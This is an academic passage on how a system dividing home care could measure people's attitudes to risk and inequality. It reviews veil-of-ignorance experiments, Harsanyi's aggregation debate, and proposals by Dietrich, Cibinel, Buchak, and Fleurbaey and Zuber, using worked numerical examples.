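The midpoint of 45 hours describes how much good home care would do one person. A system that divides care between people also needs an estimate of how many hours in total the respondent would give up for a more equal division. A designer can infer this from the respondent's own curve, using Harsanyi's argument, or ask the respondent directly for an impersonal judgment.

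### Three versions of the home care question

An interviewer could ask the respondent any of these questions:

- Own lottery: You have an even chance of receiving 100 hours of care or none. How many hours for sure would be exactly as good?
- Random place: In one town, half of the people who need care get 100 hours and the other half get none. In another, they all get the same number of hours. You will need care in one of these towns and have an equal chance of being any of the people who need it. How many hours each would make the equal town exactly as good?
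- Strangers: Two people you will never meet have the same need for care. You will neither receive any of it nor pay for it. How many hours each would be exactly as good as 100 for one and none for the other?

Suppose the respondent answers 36, 33 and 40. The table lists what could have pulled each answer below the average of 50.

| Possible cause | Own lottery | Random place | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
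| Later hours do less good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intrinsic risk attitude | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probability weighting | Yes | Yes | No, but people may misjudge shares of a population in a similar way |
| Fear of loss | Yes | Yes | Only on the strangers' behalf |
| Process utility | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inequality aversion | No | Yes | Yes |

The answer about strangers, which is 10 hours below the average, is the easiest to interpret. If the respondent thinks care does strangers as much good as it would do the respondent, diminishing value accounts for 5 of those hours, because the respondent's midpoint was 45, and inequality aversion accounts for the other 5.

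The random-place answer differs from the own-lottery answer by only 3 hours, which may reflect inequality aversion, since the respondent's own prospects are the same in both questions. The other 14 hours of the gap below the average have the same mixture of causes as before.

If a system fitted a power curve to the answer to the question about a person's own lottery, it would treat an extra hour as worth about 1.7 times as much to someone with 10 hours as to someone with 50. The ratio would be about 1.8 for the random-place question and 1.5 for the question about strangers.

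### Why a random place is still a gamble

The random-place question asks respondents to take the position of Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anyone. This prevents them from favouring themselves, but they still face a lottery. A respondent concerned only with the care they would receive will answer 36 again, and their dislike of gambling will look like a moral judgment about the two towns.

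Pattanaik's 1968 critique asked whose attitude to risk the person behind the veil should bring. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, explains why neither Vickrey's version of the argument nor Harsanyi's gives a satisfactory answer. In 1960 Vickrey described the observer as a potential immigrant to a society, with an equal chance of ending up in each person's circumstances. Immigrants keep their own utility curves, so they can disagree. Suppose one town gives everyone 40 hours of care and another gives half the people 100 hours and the rest none. The home care respondent, who finds a coin flip between 100 hours and none as good as 36 hours, would choose the equal town. A bolder immigrant, who finds the same coin flip as good as 45 hours, would choose the unequal one. Both are impartial, and they may agree about how much good each hour does.

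Harsanyi wanted the observer to adopt the tastes of the people affected. On his view, if everyone who needs care is as bold as the second immigrant, the respondent should choose the unequal town. But when people's tastes differ, their answers to lottery questions can't show how their utility scales compare, as in the example of Ann and Bob. That comparison can determine the result. Hammond shows that if the observer shrinks everyone else's utility scale far enough, one person's preferences decide every choice among a given set of outcomes.

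Hammond's solution is to let the observer choose the chances of becoming each person. In an example adapted from Sen, one person loves cricket and another loves baseball. An observer might accept a slightly higher chance of being the baseball fan at a cricket match in return for a lower chance of being the cricket fan at a baseball game. The rate at which she trades one chance for the other shows how she compares the two people's utilities. This makes the scales definite for each observer, but Hammond acknowledges that observers might still use different scales. The questions are also lotteries, so an interviewer who used them would still be measuring the observer's attitude to risk.

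In Grant and colleagues' version, the observer applies her own risk attitude to the lottery over identities, but judges the risks in each person's life from that person's point of view. She can therefore respect a patient's willingness to risk an operation without sharing it. Her own risk attitude still affects how she ranks societies. The philosopher Lara Buchak has asked what that attitude should be, and uses her answer to argue for giving extra weight to the worse-off.

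### Keeping everyone's risk the same

Economists based some measures of inequality on the assumption that attitudes to risk and to inequality coincide. Anthony Atkinson borrowed methods from the measurement of risk for his 1970 scale, which measures inequality aversion by how much income a society would give up for a more equal distribution. Studies that used the scale often asked people to compare income distributions with the same average. Someone who prefers the more equal distribution may be averse to inequality, to risk or to both.

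In *Choices in Egalitarian Distribution* (1999), a working paper that became *Inequality aversion versus risk aversion* (2003), Kroll and Davidovitz separated aversion to inequality from aversion to risk by changing how equal the results would be without changing anyone's own risk. In their experiment, 211 eight-year-olds in Israel chose between two ways of winning chocolate bars and other sweets. The experimenter could throw a die once for the whole group, so that all the children won or lost together, or once for each child. An even number won a larger prize, and an odd number won one bar.

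When an even number won four bars under either method, 54% of the children chose the common throw, 34% chose individual throws and 12% did not mind. In a second group, an even number won only three bars under the common throw, so choosing it meant giving up a fifth of the average prize for equality, and only 30% did. In a third group, an even number won five bars under the common throw, and 56% chose it. About half the children lived on a kibbutz, a community that shares income more or less equally, but Kroll and Davidovitz found no significant difference between them and the children from the city.

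A system that adds up utilities could never rank the common throw above the other method. Each child has the same chance of each prize under both, so the expected sum of utilities is the same whatever the shape of the curve. If the children prefer the common throw out of a concern for equality, no amount of curvature can represent that preference.

The children may have had other reasons, though. Some may have found it more fun to win or lose together, which would be process utility. Others may have disliked only the thought of getting less than a classmate, and Kroll and Davidovitz did not try to distinguish this from a concern about getting more.

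Later experiments with the same idea produced less consistent results. Davidovitz and Kroll (2004), in *On the Attitude Towards Inequality*, found inequality aversion only among middle-income participants. In Davidovitz's *Risk level and inequality preference* (2008), people preferred individual gambles when the risk was low or medium, and chose the common gamble only when the risk was high. If attitudes to inequality change with the amount of risk, a designer can't measure attitudes to risk and to inequality once each and add them together.

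### Comparing own risks with choices that affect others

The clearest test of the random-place question gives people the same gamble with and without somebody else in it. *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Hörisch, 2008) ran this test with 167 students in Mannheim. Each participant had 12 units of money to divide between a better and a worse position, and lost half of every unit moved to the worse one. Moving nothing therefore left 12 units in the better position and none in the worse, while moving eight left four in each.

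In the one-person version, a random draw decided which position's money the participant received, and nobody received the rest. In the veil version, which 131 of the students also played, another participant received the rest. The participant's own chances and payments were the same in both versions, so any difference in choices must come from the other person's presence.

On average, participants moved 3.07 units when they were alone in the gamble and 3.48 behind the veil. To compare these choices with the home care curves, suppose that a participant maximises expected utility with a power curve. They will move units until another half unit in the worse position adds as much utility as a whole unit in the better position. If they move t units, the exponent a satisfies

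1 − a = ln 2 / ln[(12 − t) / (t/2)]

The table applies this formula to the averages. The exponents are rough because they treat each group's average as the choice of one person.

| Participants | Average moved, alone | Average moved, behind the veil | Exponent, alone | Exponent, behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.07 | 3.48 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Women | 3.69 | 5.00 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Men | 2.72 | 2.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

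The veil changed women's choices a lot but men's hardly at all, so we can learn little about fairness from men's choices behind it. A system that shared out care according to the gambles women chose for themselves would give an extra hour about 2.1 times as much weight for someone with 10 hours as for someone with 50. If it used women's choices behind the veil instead, the ratio would be about 3.

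People's responses to the veil also varied a lot. Among those who played both versions, 44% moved the same amount each time, 35% moved more behind the veil and 21% moved less. Some of those who moved less may have wanted to avoid wasting money that somebody else could have received. The difference for the whole sample was significant when Hörisch compared each person's two choices (p = 0.037), but not when she compared the two sets of choices without matching them by person (p = 0.20). Only 40 women played behind the veil, so the size of the gap between men and women is uncertain.

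Hörisch also tested a common criticism of Rawls, that someone behind the veil would insist on full equality only if they were infinitely averse to risk. When they were alone, 4.2% of participants chose four units in each position, and 13.7% did so behind the veil. Hörisch, who published the study in 2010 as Schildberg-Hörisch, concluded that people can want full equality without extreme risk aversion if they care enough about equality itself. Her result supports this, but most participants did not follow Rawls's rule. A group of 36 students made the same division knowing that they held the better position. They moved only 1.61 units on average, so the veil reduced selfishness even though it left risk in place.

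Some earlier studies used the random-place question without a one-person gamble for comparison. In Johannesson and Gerdtham's *A pilot test of using the veil of ignorance approach* (1995), respondents chose between societies with different average incomes and distributions. They would give up 1 Swedish krona in the richer group for 0.35 in the poorer one, so they valued a krona in the poorer group nearly three times as highly. This ratio did not depend on the gap between the two groups' incomes, whereas it would rise with the gap if utility followed a power curve. As Hörisch points out, researchers can read such answers as attitudes to inequality only if they assume that respondents are risk-neutral.

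Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, measured the two attitudes separately. Participants chose between imagined lotteries and between imagined societies, and the choices about inequality involved no risk. The median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. For a power curve, relative risk aversion is 1 minus the exponent, so a value of 2 means that an extra unit of income is worth four times as much to someone with half the income. The average gamble in Hörisch's experiment implies a value of only about 0.4. People may be more cautious about a whole income than about a few euros, so a designer should be wary of applying either number to a different good.

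Most participants in the study by Carlsson and colleagues were also willing to pay to live in a more equal society. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality. In the model that the researchers fitted, making someone richer can reduce social welfare if their income is already above a certain level, because society becomes less equal. This can't happen if social welfare is a sum of rising utility curves, because extra income for anyone increases the sum.

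Bosmans and Schokkaert (2004), in *Social Welfare, the Veil of Ignorance and Purely Individual Risk*, come closest to directly comparing the three home care questions. They asked Belgian undergraduates to compare income distributions as a direct ethical judgment, from behind a veil of ignorance, and as a purely personal risk. The three sets of answers had important similarities. The ethical and personal risk answers differed most, and the veil of ignorance answers fell in between, as you would expect if people behind the veil are partly judging a society and partly looking after themselves.

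Bosmans and Schokkaert also found that rank-dependent utility, which allows for probability weighting, fitted the answers no better than expected utility for any of the three types of question. Correcting the veil answers with a standard weighting curve would therefore be hard to justify here, although other ideas from outside expected utility theory described the answers fairly well.

Averages can be similar even when individuals' attitudes are unrelated, so correlations matter too. Climate economists often use a single number, the elasticity of marginal utility, to represent attitudes to risk, to inequality between people and to differences in income over time (*Siblings, not triplets*, 2009). For that paper, Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 people about all three and found that their attitudes were only weakly correlated. A correlation of 0.2, for example, would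 mean that differences in people's risk attitudes account for only 4% of the variation in their inequality aversion. A designer could not then reliably use a person's choices between gambles to predict how that person would divide a good between others.

In the more recent research on life satisfaction, most participants were more averse to inequality than to risk. This suggests that utility curves based on people's choices about their own risks will often make a system less egalitarian than people want. But Hörisch's male participants showed almost no difference between the two aversions, and some of Davidovitz's participants preferred the less equal gamble. The direction of the error seems to depend on the person and the question.

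### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied the random-place idea to an AI system. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. In each study, a participant and three other players harvested trees in fields that ranged from very sparse to very dense, and an AI assistant could help them. The participant chose whether the assistant would follow a principle of helping the players who started with the greatest disadvantage or one of collecting as many trees as possible by helping the players in the densest fields.

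Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs ("behind the veil"), and others chose after. In the largest study of the basic task, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5). Two other studies that described the other players as human, including one in which participants moved around a virtual field, found effects in the same direction.

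After the task, the researchers measured attitudes to risk with a questionnaire and asked participants to explain their choice. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for risk attitudes and 2.5% or less for political orientation. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that considerations of fairness influenced choices more than risk did.

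The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A short questionnaire about risk in general is a noisy measure of how someone feels about a particular field of trees, which lowers the percentage it can explain. The measure of fairness came from people's explanations of the choice they had just made. Someone who picked the principle for the disadvantaged out of caution could easily call it fair afterwards. One participant expressed both motives, mentioning not knowing which field they would get and then writing, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone."

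In the fourth study, the researchers told participants that the other players were computer bots. The veil made people more likely to help the worst-off even though no other person could benefit. The task therefore resembles Hörisch's one-person gamble, and caution about one's own field is an obvious explanation. Yet risk attitudes accounted for only 8.9% of the variation in that study, while mentions of fairness accounted for 29.8%. Participants may have applied a habit of fairness to the bots, or the questionnaire may have missed the relevant kind of caution. A version that paid participants for each possible field, with no other players, would help separate these explanations.

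Choices behind the veil also seemed more stable. The researchers moved participants to a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now lose by that choice. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, the rates were similar, at 29% and 33%. A designer would want this stability in an AI's objective, so that people don't reject the objective as soon as they learn how it affects them. However, the second choice was hypothetical and came only minutes after the first.

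A designer learns very little about curvature even from a stable choice between two principles. Suppose an assistant can give 10 more hours to someone who has 10, or 15 more to someone who has 50. Under the power form, anyone with an exponent below about 0.70 will help the person with 10 hours. The home care respondent, at 0.68, would only just make that choice, while someone who followed Rawls's rule would make it however many hours the other person could gain. To tell these two respondents apart, the interviewer has to keep raising the 15 hours until the respondent changes their mind.

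### Getting a usable answer about strangers

The question about strangers is a better basis for dividing care, because answers to the random-place question still depend on the respondent's attitude to risk. However, respondents lose nothing by answering the question about strangers carelessly or giving the answer that sounds kindest. Hörisch therefore prefers choices that affect the respondent's own payment. She also notes that people judging for others can impose an unequal division without risking the bad outcome themselves.

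Stakes may explain some of the disagreement about how egalitarian people are. In the studies that Hörisch reviews, about 20% of participants in two experiments with paid choices behind a veil of ignorance acted in line with Rawls's rule. In another experiment, with unpaid choices and compulsory participation, 65% to 83% did. The experiments also differed in other ways. An interviewer could give respondents' answers real stakes by carrying out some of their decisions. For example, the interviewer could tell them that one answer, drawn at random, will determine how a charity divides hours of care between two real people.

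The wording also matters. In the fifth study by Weidinger and colleagues, participants saw bar charts of the results and the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of descriptions, and the veil no longer had a significant effect on their choices. The researchers think that verbal descriptions encourage moral reasoning, but a phrase such as "most disadvantaged" may also suggest which answer is expected. An interviewer can ask the question with and without such words and check whether the answer of 40 hours changes.

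Respondents who face no risk themselves may still show distortions that resemble probability weighting. *Biases in choices about fairness* reports that people's judgments about distributions follow patterns known from prospect theory as the percentage of people who gain or lose changes. A respondent might therefore give too much weight to the 10% of a town who receive no care, just as they would to a 10% chance of receiving none. The home care question avoids percentages by describing two people, and a longer interview could describe ten.

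Some people's judgments don't fit a concave curve. In their survey *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) report that a large fraction of participants reject the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, which holds that moving some of a good from a person who has more to one who has less improves the distribution, provided that the two do not swap places. Any system that adds up the same concave curve for everyone follows this principle. The interviewer should therefore ask whether moving 5 hours from someone with 80 to someone with 20 would be an improvement. If the respondent says no, fitting an exponent to their other answers would misrepresent their views.

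People who say no may have a good reason. Schokkaert and Tarroux also find that people care a great deal about where income differences come from. Someone might think the person with 80 hours is more seriously ill, or has paid for the extra care. The question therefore has to state that both strangers have the same need, and a system that used the answer would have to account for different needs separately.

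The people in these experiments are also unlike the people a care system would serve. They include eight-year-olds, Belgian undergraduates, British users of a paid survey website, and students in Mannheim, most of whom were men and had studied some economics. Even a perfect measurement of their inequality aversion would not settle how a town should divide home care. The designer would need to ask the people who receive the care and those who pay for it.

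Respondents may also confuse goods with well-being. Suppose an interviewer wants to measure inequality aversion separately from the diminishing value of hours, and so describes the strangers' well-being on a scale from 0 to 100. A respondent with no inequality aversion should say that 50 points each is as good as 100 for one and none for the other. But points on a scale look like any other good, so the respondent may treat them like hours and answer 45 each instead.

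If the designer takes this answer literally, the system will count diminishing value twice. The riskless curve for hours already has an exponent of 0.87. Applying that exponent again to well-being gives about 0.76, so the system will treat 40 hours each as equal to the all-or-nothing division, although the respondent's real answer was 45. A respondent who truly gave up 5 hours for equality would produce the same result. The designer can avoid this confusion by asking about hours of care and describing what they provide. Comparing the answer with the riskless midpoint then gives an estimate of how much of it comes from inequality aversion.

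## Deciding whether people's attitudes to risk belong in the objective

For the home care respondent, correcting for probability weighting left almost no intrinsic risk attitude, but that won't be true of everybody. Suppose follow-up questions had shown that the respondent treats a 50% chance as 50% and has no particular fear of gambling or of losses. The coin-flip answer of 36 hours and the midpoint of 45 hours would then both be accurate. The designer would have two curves for the same person, a utility curve with an exponent of 0.68 and a riskless value curve with an exponent of 0.87. The difference between them would be a genuine dislike of risk in value.

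The two curves can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a system can give two people with the same need 42 hours of care each, or 100 hours to one and none to the other. If it adds up utilities, the equal division scores 1.11 and the unequal one scores 1. If it adds up riskless values, the equal division scores 0.94 and the unequal one still scores 1, so the system gives all the care to one person. The decision therefore depends on whether the curve includes the respondent's attitude to risk, even though neither option involves any risk.

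### Utility as the meaning of well-being

Harsanyi would have told the designer to use the utility curve. In his view, vNM utility is well-being once the scales are correctly aligned, so there is no separate attitude to risk to remove. John Broome later gave more systematic arguments for the same view, which he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis.

Amartya Sen in the 1970s and John Weymark in 1991 replied that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem yields a sum of vNM utilities without connecting them to well-being. The sum is also only one way to express the moral ranking. Dietrich cites Weymark's point that raising e to the power of each person's utility and multiplying the results ranks every option in the same order as adding the utilities. Nothing in Harsanyi's conditions identifies the sum, rather than the product, as the total amount of good. Mongin and Pivato (2018) stress that this objection differs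 from the familiar ethical objections to utilitarianism. A committed utilitarian could agree with Sen and want a better measure of well-being.

Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi against the charge that he confused utility with well-being. Early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham told their readers to add up the good and bad that an act does to each person. Greaves argues that because they wrote before decision theory existed, their words "well-being" and "happiness" did not refer to one precise quantity, and several scales fitted what they meant. If that is right, there was no exact quantity of well-being for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. He proposed one way to make the word precise and then asked whether utilitarianism, understood in that way, was true.

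Greaves thinks that each side relied on a bad theory of meaning. Harsanyi's position appeals to people who believe that a quantity has only the meaning a measuring procedure gives it, while his critics' position appeals to people who believe that "well-being" has a precise meaning without any such procedure. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", though she presents her conclusion about what "well-being" actually means as tentative.

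Greaves's argument may well clear Harsanyi of a mistake, but it doesn't help the designer much. If "well-being" can refer to either curve, the system still has to choose between 42 hours each and 100 hours for one person, and somebody will go without care if it chooses the second. Because of her argument, though, a designer who prefers riskless value can't just say that this is what "well-being" means, and needs a moral reason for using that scale.

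The debate also matters less if the utility curve and the riskless value curve are similar. Among the economics students whom Abdellaoui and colleagues interviewed, average utility and average riskless value were close once the analysis allowed for probability weighting. A designer who finds the same for the people a system serves can leave the debate unresolved.

### Well-being on its own scale

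If Sen and Weymark are right and everyone is averse to risk in well-being, each person's vNM utility is a concave function of their well-being, so the same improvement adds more utility for someone who is badly off. A system that maximizes the sum of these utilities would therefore follow prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Harsanyi did not intend this, and Dietrich finds it ironic that a dedicated utilitarian was in effect a prioritarian.

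Some designers will want a system that gives priority to the worse off, but the utility curve sets the amount of priority by people's dislike of risk. The home care respondent's impersonal judgment suggests a different amount. The respondent found 40 hours each for two strangers as good as 100 for one and none for the other. With the riskless value curve, that answer implies that the respondent raises each person's value to the power of about 0.87 before adding. The intrinsic risk attitude would make the power 0.78, which gives more priority to the worse off. A designer who wants such priority can therefore use riskless value for each person and base the extra priority on the question about strangers.

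Removing the risk attitude is harder to defend when the system has to make risky choices. A system that maximises expected riskless value would turn down a sure 44 hours of care for the respondent and take a coin flip between 100 hours and none, although the respondent would have accepted even a sure 36 hours instead of the flip. Only one person is involved, so the choice raises no question of fairness, and the system would be ignoring that person's considered preference about their own care.

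### Giving society the average attitude

Dietrich proposes a way to keep risk attitudes out of riskless choices but let them affect risky ones. He starts from a new version of Harsanyi's theorem, which shows that Harsanyi assumed, without stating it, that society is neutral to risk in its total welfare even if every person in it is cautious. Dietrich suggests that society should instead be impartial between people's risk attitudes by adopting their average.

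In his risk-impartial utilitarianism, the system first adds up everyone's well-being in each possible result. It then ranks risky options by the expected value of

(e^(ρW) − 1) / ρ

where W is total well-being and ρ is the average of people's intrinsic risk attitudes. When nothing is uncertain, the formula ranks options by total well-being and people's risk attitudes have no effect.

Suppose well-being runs from 0 to 100 points. Ann is cautious, with a ρ of −0.02, and finds an even chance of 30 or 60 points as good as 42.8 for sure. Bob is bold, with a ρ of 0.02, and finds the same gamble as good as 47.2 for sure. Their average ρ is zero, so a society of Ann and Bob is neutral to risk although neither of them is.

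A more serious difficulty arises when everyone has the same attitude to risk. Suppose two people are both like Ann, and a single coin flip decides whether a new care programme leaves both of them with 60 points or both with 30. The current programme leaves each with 42. Both prefer the new programme, which is as good to them as a certain 42.8. But the system applies the attitude of −0.02 to the total, which will be 120 or 60, and values this gamble the same as a certain total of about 81.5. The current programme gives a total of 84, so the system keeps it even though both people prefer the new one. In a town of 100 people like Ann, the system would value the new programme at only about 30.3 points each, barely above its worst result of 30.

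This happens because ρ measures caution per point, and a larger population has more points at stake. If a separate coin decided each person's result, the formula would agree with them exactly. Applying ρ to average well-being instead would fix the single-coin case, but the system would then take too much risk with separate coins, because good and bad luck would largely cancel out in the average. A designer who adopts Dietrich's proposal therefore has to check whether the risks affect people together or separately.

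Dietrich also considers two simpler rules. The first adds up everyone's expected well-being, which gives a consistent ranking but can override a unanimous preference. The second replaces each person's gamble with the sure amount of well-being they find equally good, and adds up those amounts. This rule never overrides a unanimous preference, but society's choices may violate expected utility theory. Dietrich finds it hard to say which of the two is better.

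The rule based on sure equivalents seems to give the right answer about who should bear a risk. Grant and colleagues imagine an observer who has an even chance of getting some good and can face that chance either as one person or as another. If both people value the good equally, Harsanyi's observer doesn't care which of them she is. But if one of them is more comfortable with the risk, the observer might well prefer to face it as that person.

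Suppose one home care schedule gives 45 points for sure and another gives an even chance of 30 or 60. The sure equivalents add up to 92.2 if Ann gets the sure schedule and Bob the uncertain one, and to 87.8 if they swap. Total expected well-being is 90 either way, so a system that used only expected well-being would rank the two arrangements equally. But Ann and Bob would each choose the first, and it lowers no one's expected well-being. Matching people with the schedules they prefer in this way is probably the least controversial reason for an AI system to learn about their attitudes to risk.

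### Letting each person's attitude affect their priority

The philosopher Pietro Cibinel goes further and would count risk attitudes even when there is no risk. He accepts Sen and Weymark's claim that well-being has its own scale, but still recommends adding up vNM utilities. He interprets each person's utility as the moral weight of their well-being, and calls the result the Risk-Priority View. A cautious person then gets more priority when they are badly off, and a bold person when they are well off.

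This requires a way to line up the utility curves of people with different attitudes to risk. Cibinel suggests choosing a moderately bad and a moderately good level of well-being, then giving one point of well-being the same moral weight for a cautious person at the bad level, a bold person at the good level, and a risk-neutral person at any level. He offers this as one example of how the view could work.

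Suppose the two levels are 30 and 70 points. The table shows how much a 10-point improvement would count for Ann, Bob and someone neutral to risk.

| Improvement in well-being | Ann (cautious) | Neutral person | Bob (bold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 to 30 | 11.1 | 10 | 4.1 |
| From 45 to 55 | 6.7 | 10 | 6.7 |
| From 70 to 80 | 4.1 | 10 | 11.1 |

If Ann and Bob both have 20 points and the system can help only one of them, it will help Ann. If both have 70, it will help Bob. Either way, they start equally well off and would gain the same amount.

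Most people will at first think this is unfair. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that two results are equally good if they differ only in who gets which level of well-being. This view denies that, and it can even favour a smaller benefit. Raising Ann from 20 to 25 counts as 5.8, so the system would do that instead of raising Bob from 20 to 30. Bob has done nothing to deserve this and hasn't gambled, but he loses out because he minds risk less than Ann.

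Cibinel replies that the view doesn't favour Ann as such, because if she and Bob swapped attitudes, they would also swap priority. Bob also gets something in return, which is easiest to see if they agree on a policy before they know how well off they will be. Suppose it is equally likely that both will have 20 points or both will have 70, and that in either case the system can give one of them 10 more.

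If the system flips a coin to choose whom to help, Ann and Bob each have an equal chance of ending up with 20, 30, 70 or 80 points. Under the Risk-Priority View, Ann will have 30 or 70 and Bob will have 20 or 80. Each prospect averages 50 points. Ann prefers the view's policy because it protects her from the worst result. She finds it as good as a certain 46 points, compared with 44 for the coin flip. Bob prefers it because it improves his chance of the best result. He finds it as good as a certain 59 points, compared with 56 for the coin flip. Cibinel argues that if both would choose the policy in advance, neither can reasonably object when it turns out badly for them.

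This reply relies on good and bad circumstances being about equally common. With these numbers, Bob would prefer the coin if the chance of the bad circumstances were above about 73%. A home care service mostly sees people who are having a hard time, so Bob would repeatedly lose to Ann there and may never be in the circumstances in which he would come first. A designer who used the Risk-Priority View in such a narrow system could not justify it to him with this reply.

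Cibinel's other argument concerns responsibility. Many people think that someone who ends up badly off after choosing a gamble has a weaker claim to help than someone who had no choice. Cibinel imagines a storm in which anyone who stays at home has a 50% chance of being hit by lightning, and anyone who goes surfing has a 75% chance. One person surfs, the other stays at home, and lightning hits both. If there is only enough first aid for one, he thinks it should go to the person who stayed at home, because the surfer chose to run a greater risk. He thinks this holds even if the surfer would have been hit at home as well. He then argues that having a bold attitude is itself a choice to run greater risks through life, so the same reasoning applies even to a bold person hurt by a rock that falls through the roof.

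That last step seems weak. People choose to go surfing in a storm, but it is much less clear that they choose how they feel about risk. Measurements of attitudes to risk are also unreliable, as Smidts found with the farmers, so a system might move someone down the queue because of noise in an interview. And once people learn that cautious answers bring priority in hard times, they have a reason to exaggerate their caution. Dietrich similarly objects that adding up vNM utilities tends to favour transfers from bold people to cautious ones, and he sees no ethical justification for rewarding caution.

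### When probability weighting is a real attitude

So far, the designer has treated probability weighting as a mistake and removed it before looking for an attitude to risk. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) challenges this. She argues that a rational person has to decide how much the worse possible results of a choice should matter compared with the better ones, and that expected utility theory wrongly allows only one answer. Someone who gives the worse half of a coin flip a weight of 0.58 may understand that its chance is 50% but care more about how things turn out if they are unlucky.

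Buchak's formula is the same as in rank-dependent utility, but the weighting function, now written r, describes what the person wants, not how they misjudge chances. Dietrich groups Buchak with Wakker, who holds that utility already measures value and that only the weights reflect caution. If Buchak and Wakker are right, an analyst who corrects for probability weighting removes a person's entire attitude to risk.

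This makes a large difference behind the veil of ignorance. Suppose the respondent's value curve for hours has an exponent of 0.87, they give a 50% chance a weight of 0.42, and they may turn out to be either of two people. A town where one person gets 100 hours and the other gets none is as good as one where both get 45 if the weight is a mistake, but only as good as one where both get 37 if it is a considered attitude. The second figure is lower because someone who gives extra weight to bad results for themselves also gives extra weight to the worse-off person when they could be either.

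An observer still has to decide which attitude to risk to use when people's attitudes differ or are unknown. Buchak argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude we don't know, we should assume a cautious but reasonable one. Applying this rule to a whole society gives more weight to the interests of the worse off because they rank below others. Prioritarians also give the worse off more weight, but they base that weight on how badly off a person is, not on how many others are better off.

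But some patterns of weights don't look like an attitude that someone could defend. With Tversky and Kahneman's typical estimates, a person equally likely to be any of ten people would give the worst-off a weight of 0.29, which seems reasonable for a cautious observer. But they would also give the best-off a weight of 0.19, nearly twice an equal share of 0.1, and hardly anyone would defend that as a principle for dividing care. A consistently cautious person might instead have r(p) = p², which gives the worst-off a weight of 0.19 and the best-off only 0.01. Most of Qiu and Steiger's students were closer to this pattern, underweighting both small and large chances, so their weights may be better candidates for a real attitude than Tversky and Kahneman's.

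An interviewer could try to find out whether a respondent misjudged the chance or cares more about the bad result. They would explain that the respondent's answers weight a 50% chance of a good result as if it were 42%, and ask whether the respondent wants to keep those answers. Someone who had misjudged the chance will probably revise them. If the respondent says they care more about the bad result, the designer has a reason to keep the weight.

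Keeping the weights causes problems when a system serves several people, even if they all have the same attitude to risk. The Allais paradox can illustrate a result that Cibinel proves by adapting arguments by Jacob Nebel and Richard Bradley. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the usual Allais preferences. There is an 89% chance that Ann will receive $1 million and Bob will receive nothing. Otherwise, one of them will receive $1 million and the other a ticket with a 10 in 11 chance of winning $5 million. A planner must decide in advance who would get the ticket.

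If Bob gets the ticket, Ann has $1 million for sure and Bob has a 10% chance of $5 million. Otherwise, Ann has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, and Bob has an 11% chance of $1 million. Ann and Bob each prefer their prospects under the first plan, so both want Bob to have the ticket. But the two plans produce the same results with the same probabilities, except that Ann and Bob swap places in the 11% case. A planner who treats them alike and judges plans by their results therefore has to be indifferent.

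Buchak's defenders could reasonably resolve this conflict by giving up the rule that society must follow unanimous preferences about gambles. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2016), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that this is possible, using aggregation theorems that do not require people to satisfy expected utility theory. Given their other assumptions, however, requiring society to follow unanimous preferences is essentially equivalent to requiring the independence condition that Allais's choices violate. A designer who treats rank weights as real attitudes must therefore accept that the system will sometimes reject a plan that everyone it serves prefers.

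### Three principles that conflict

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, prove that every position on risk attitudes has some drawback of this kind. They assume the analyst has already removed mistakes such as loss aversion. They then consider three principles for judging how well off a person is when people may have different utility curves.

- Statewise dominance: if one person's situation is at least as good as another's however things turn out, it is at least as good before anyone knows how they will turn out.
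- Pareto: for a person with a given utility curve, one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high.
- Irrelevance of risk attitudes in the absence of risk: if two people rank all sure outcomes in the same way and receive the same sure outcome, they are equally well off.

Each principle seems reasonable, but no consistent ranking can satisfy all three. The home care question shows why. Suppose the respondent finds an even chance of 100 hours or none as good as 36 hours for sure, and a bolder neighbour finds it as good as 45 hours. Both always prefer more hours to fewer.

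The irrelevance principle implies that the respondent and the neighbour are equally well off if each has 100 hours, if each has 36, or if each has none. By statewise dominance, they are also equally well off when both face the coin flip, since they would be equally well off whichever way it landed. The respondent finds the coin flip as good as 36 hours, so it must be as good as 36 hours for the neighbour too. But the neighbour finds it as good as 45 hours, and the Pareto principle requires the ranking to reflect that.

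The proof doesn't involve any concern about inequality, because it compares only the situations of single individuals. Fleurbaey and Zuber also prove a version for whole societies, in which society has to respect people's preferences about risk only when no possible outcome involves inequality. The conflict remains even with this much weaker requirement.

One option is to give up statewise dominance and judge every gamble by its certainty equivalent. Fleurbaey and Zuber think this is the worst option, and illustrate the problem with incomes. A cautious person whose utility is the square root of income has an even chance of 10,000 or 40,000. A risk-neutral person has an even chance of 9,000 or 37,000. The same event decides both gambles, and the cautious person will be richer either way. But the cautious person's certainty equivalent is 22,500 and the other person's is 23,000, so the cautious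 person ranks as worse off now, even though everyone knows the ranking will reverse once the uncertainty is resolved.

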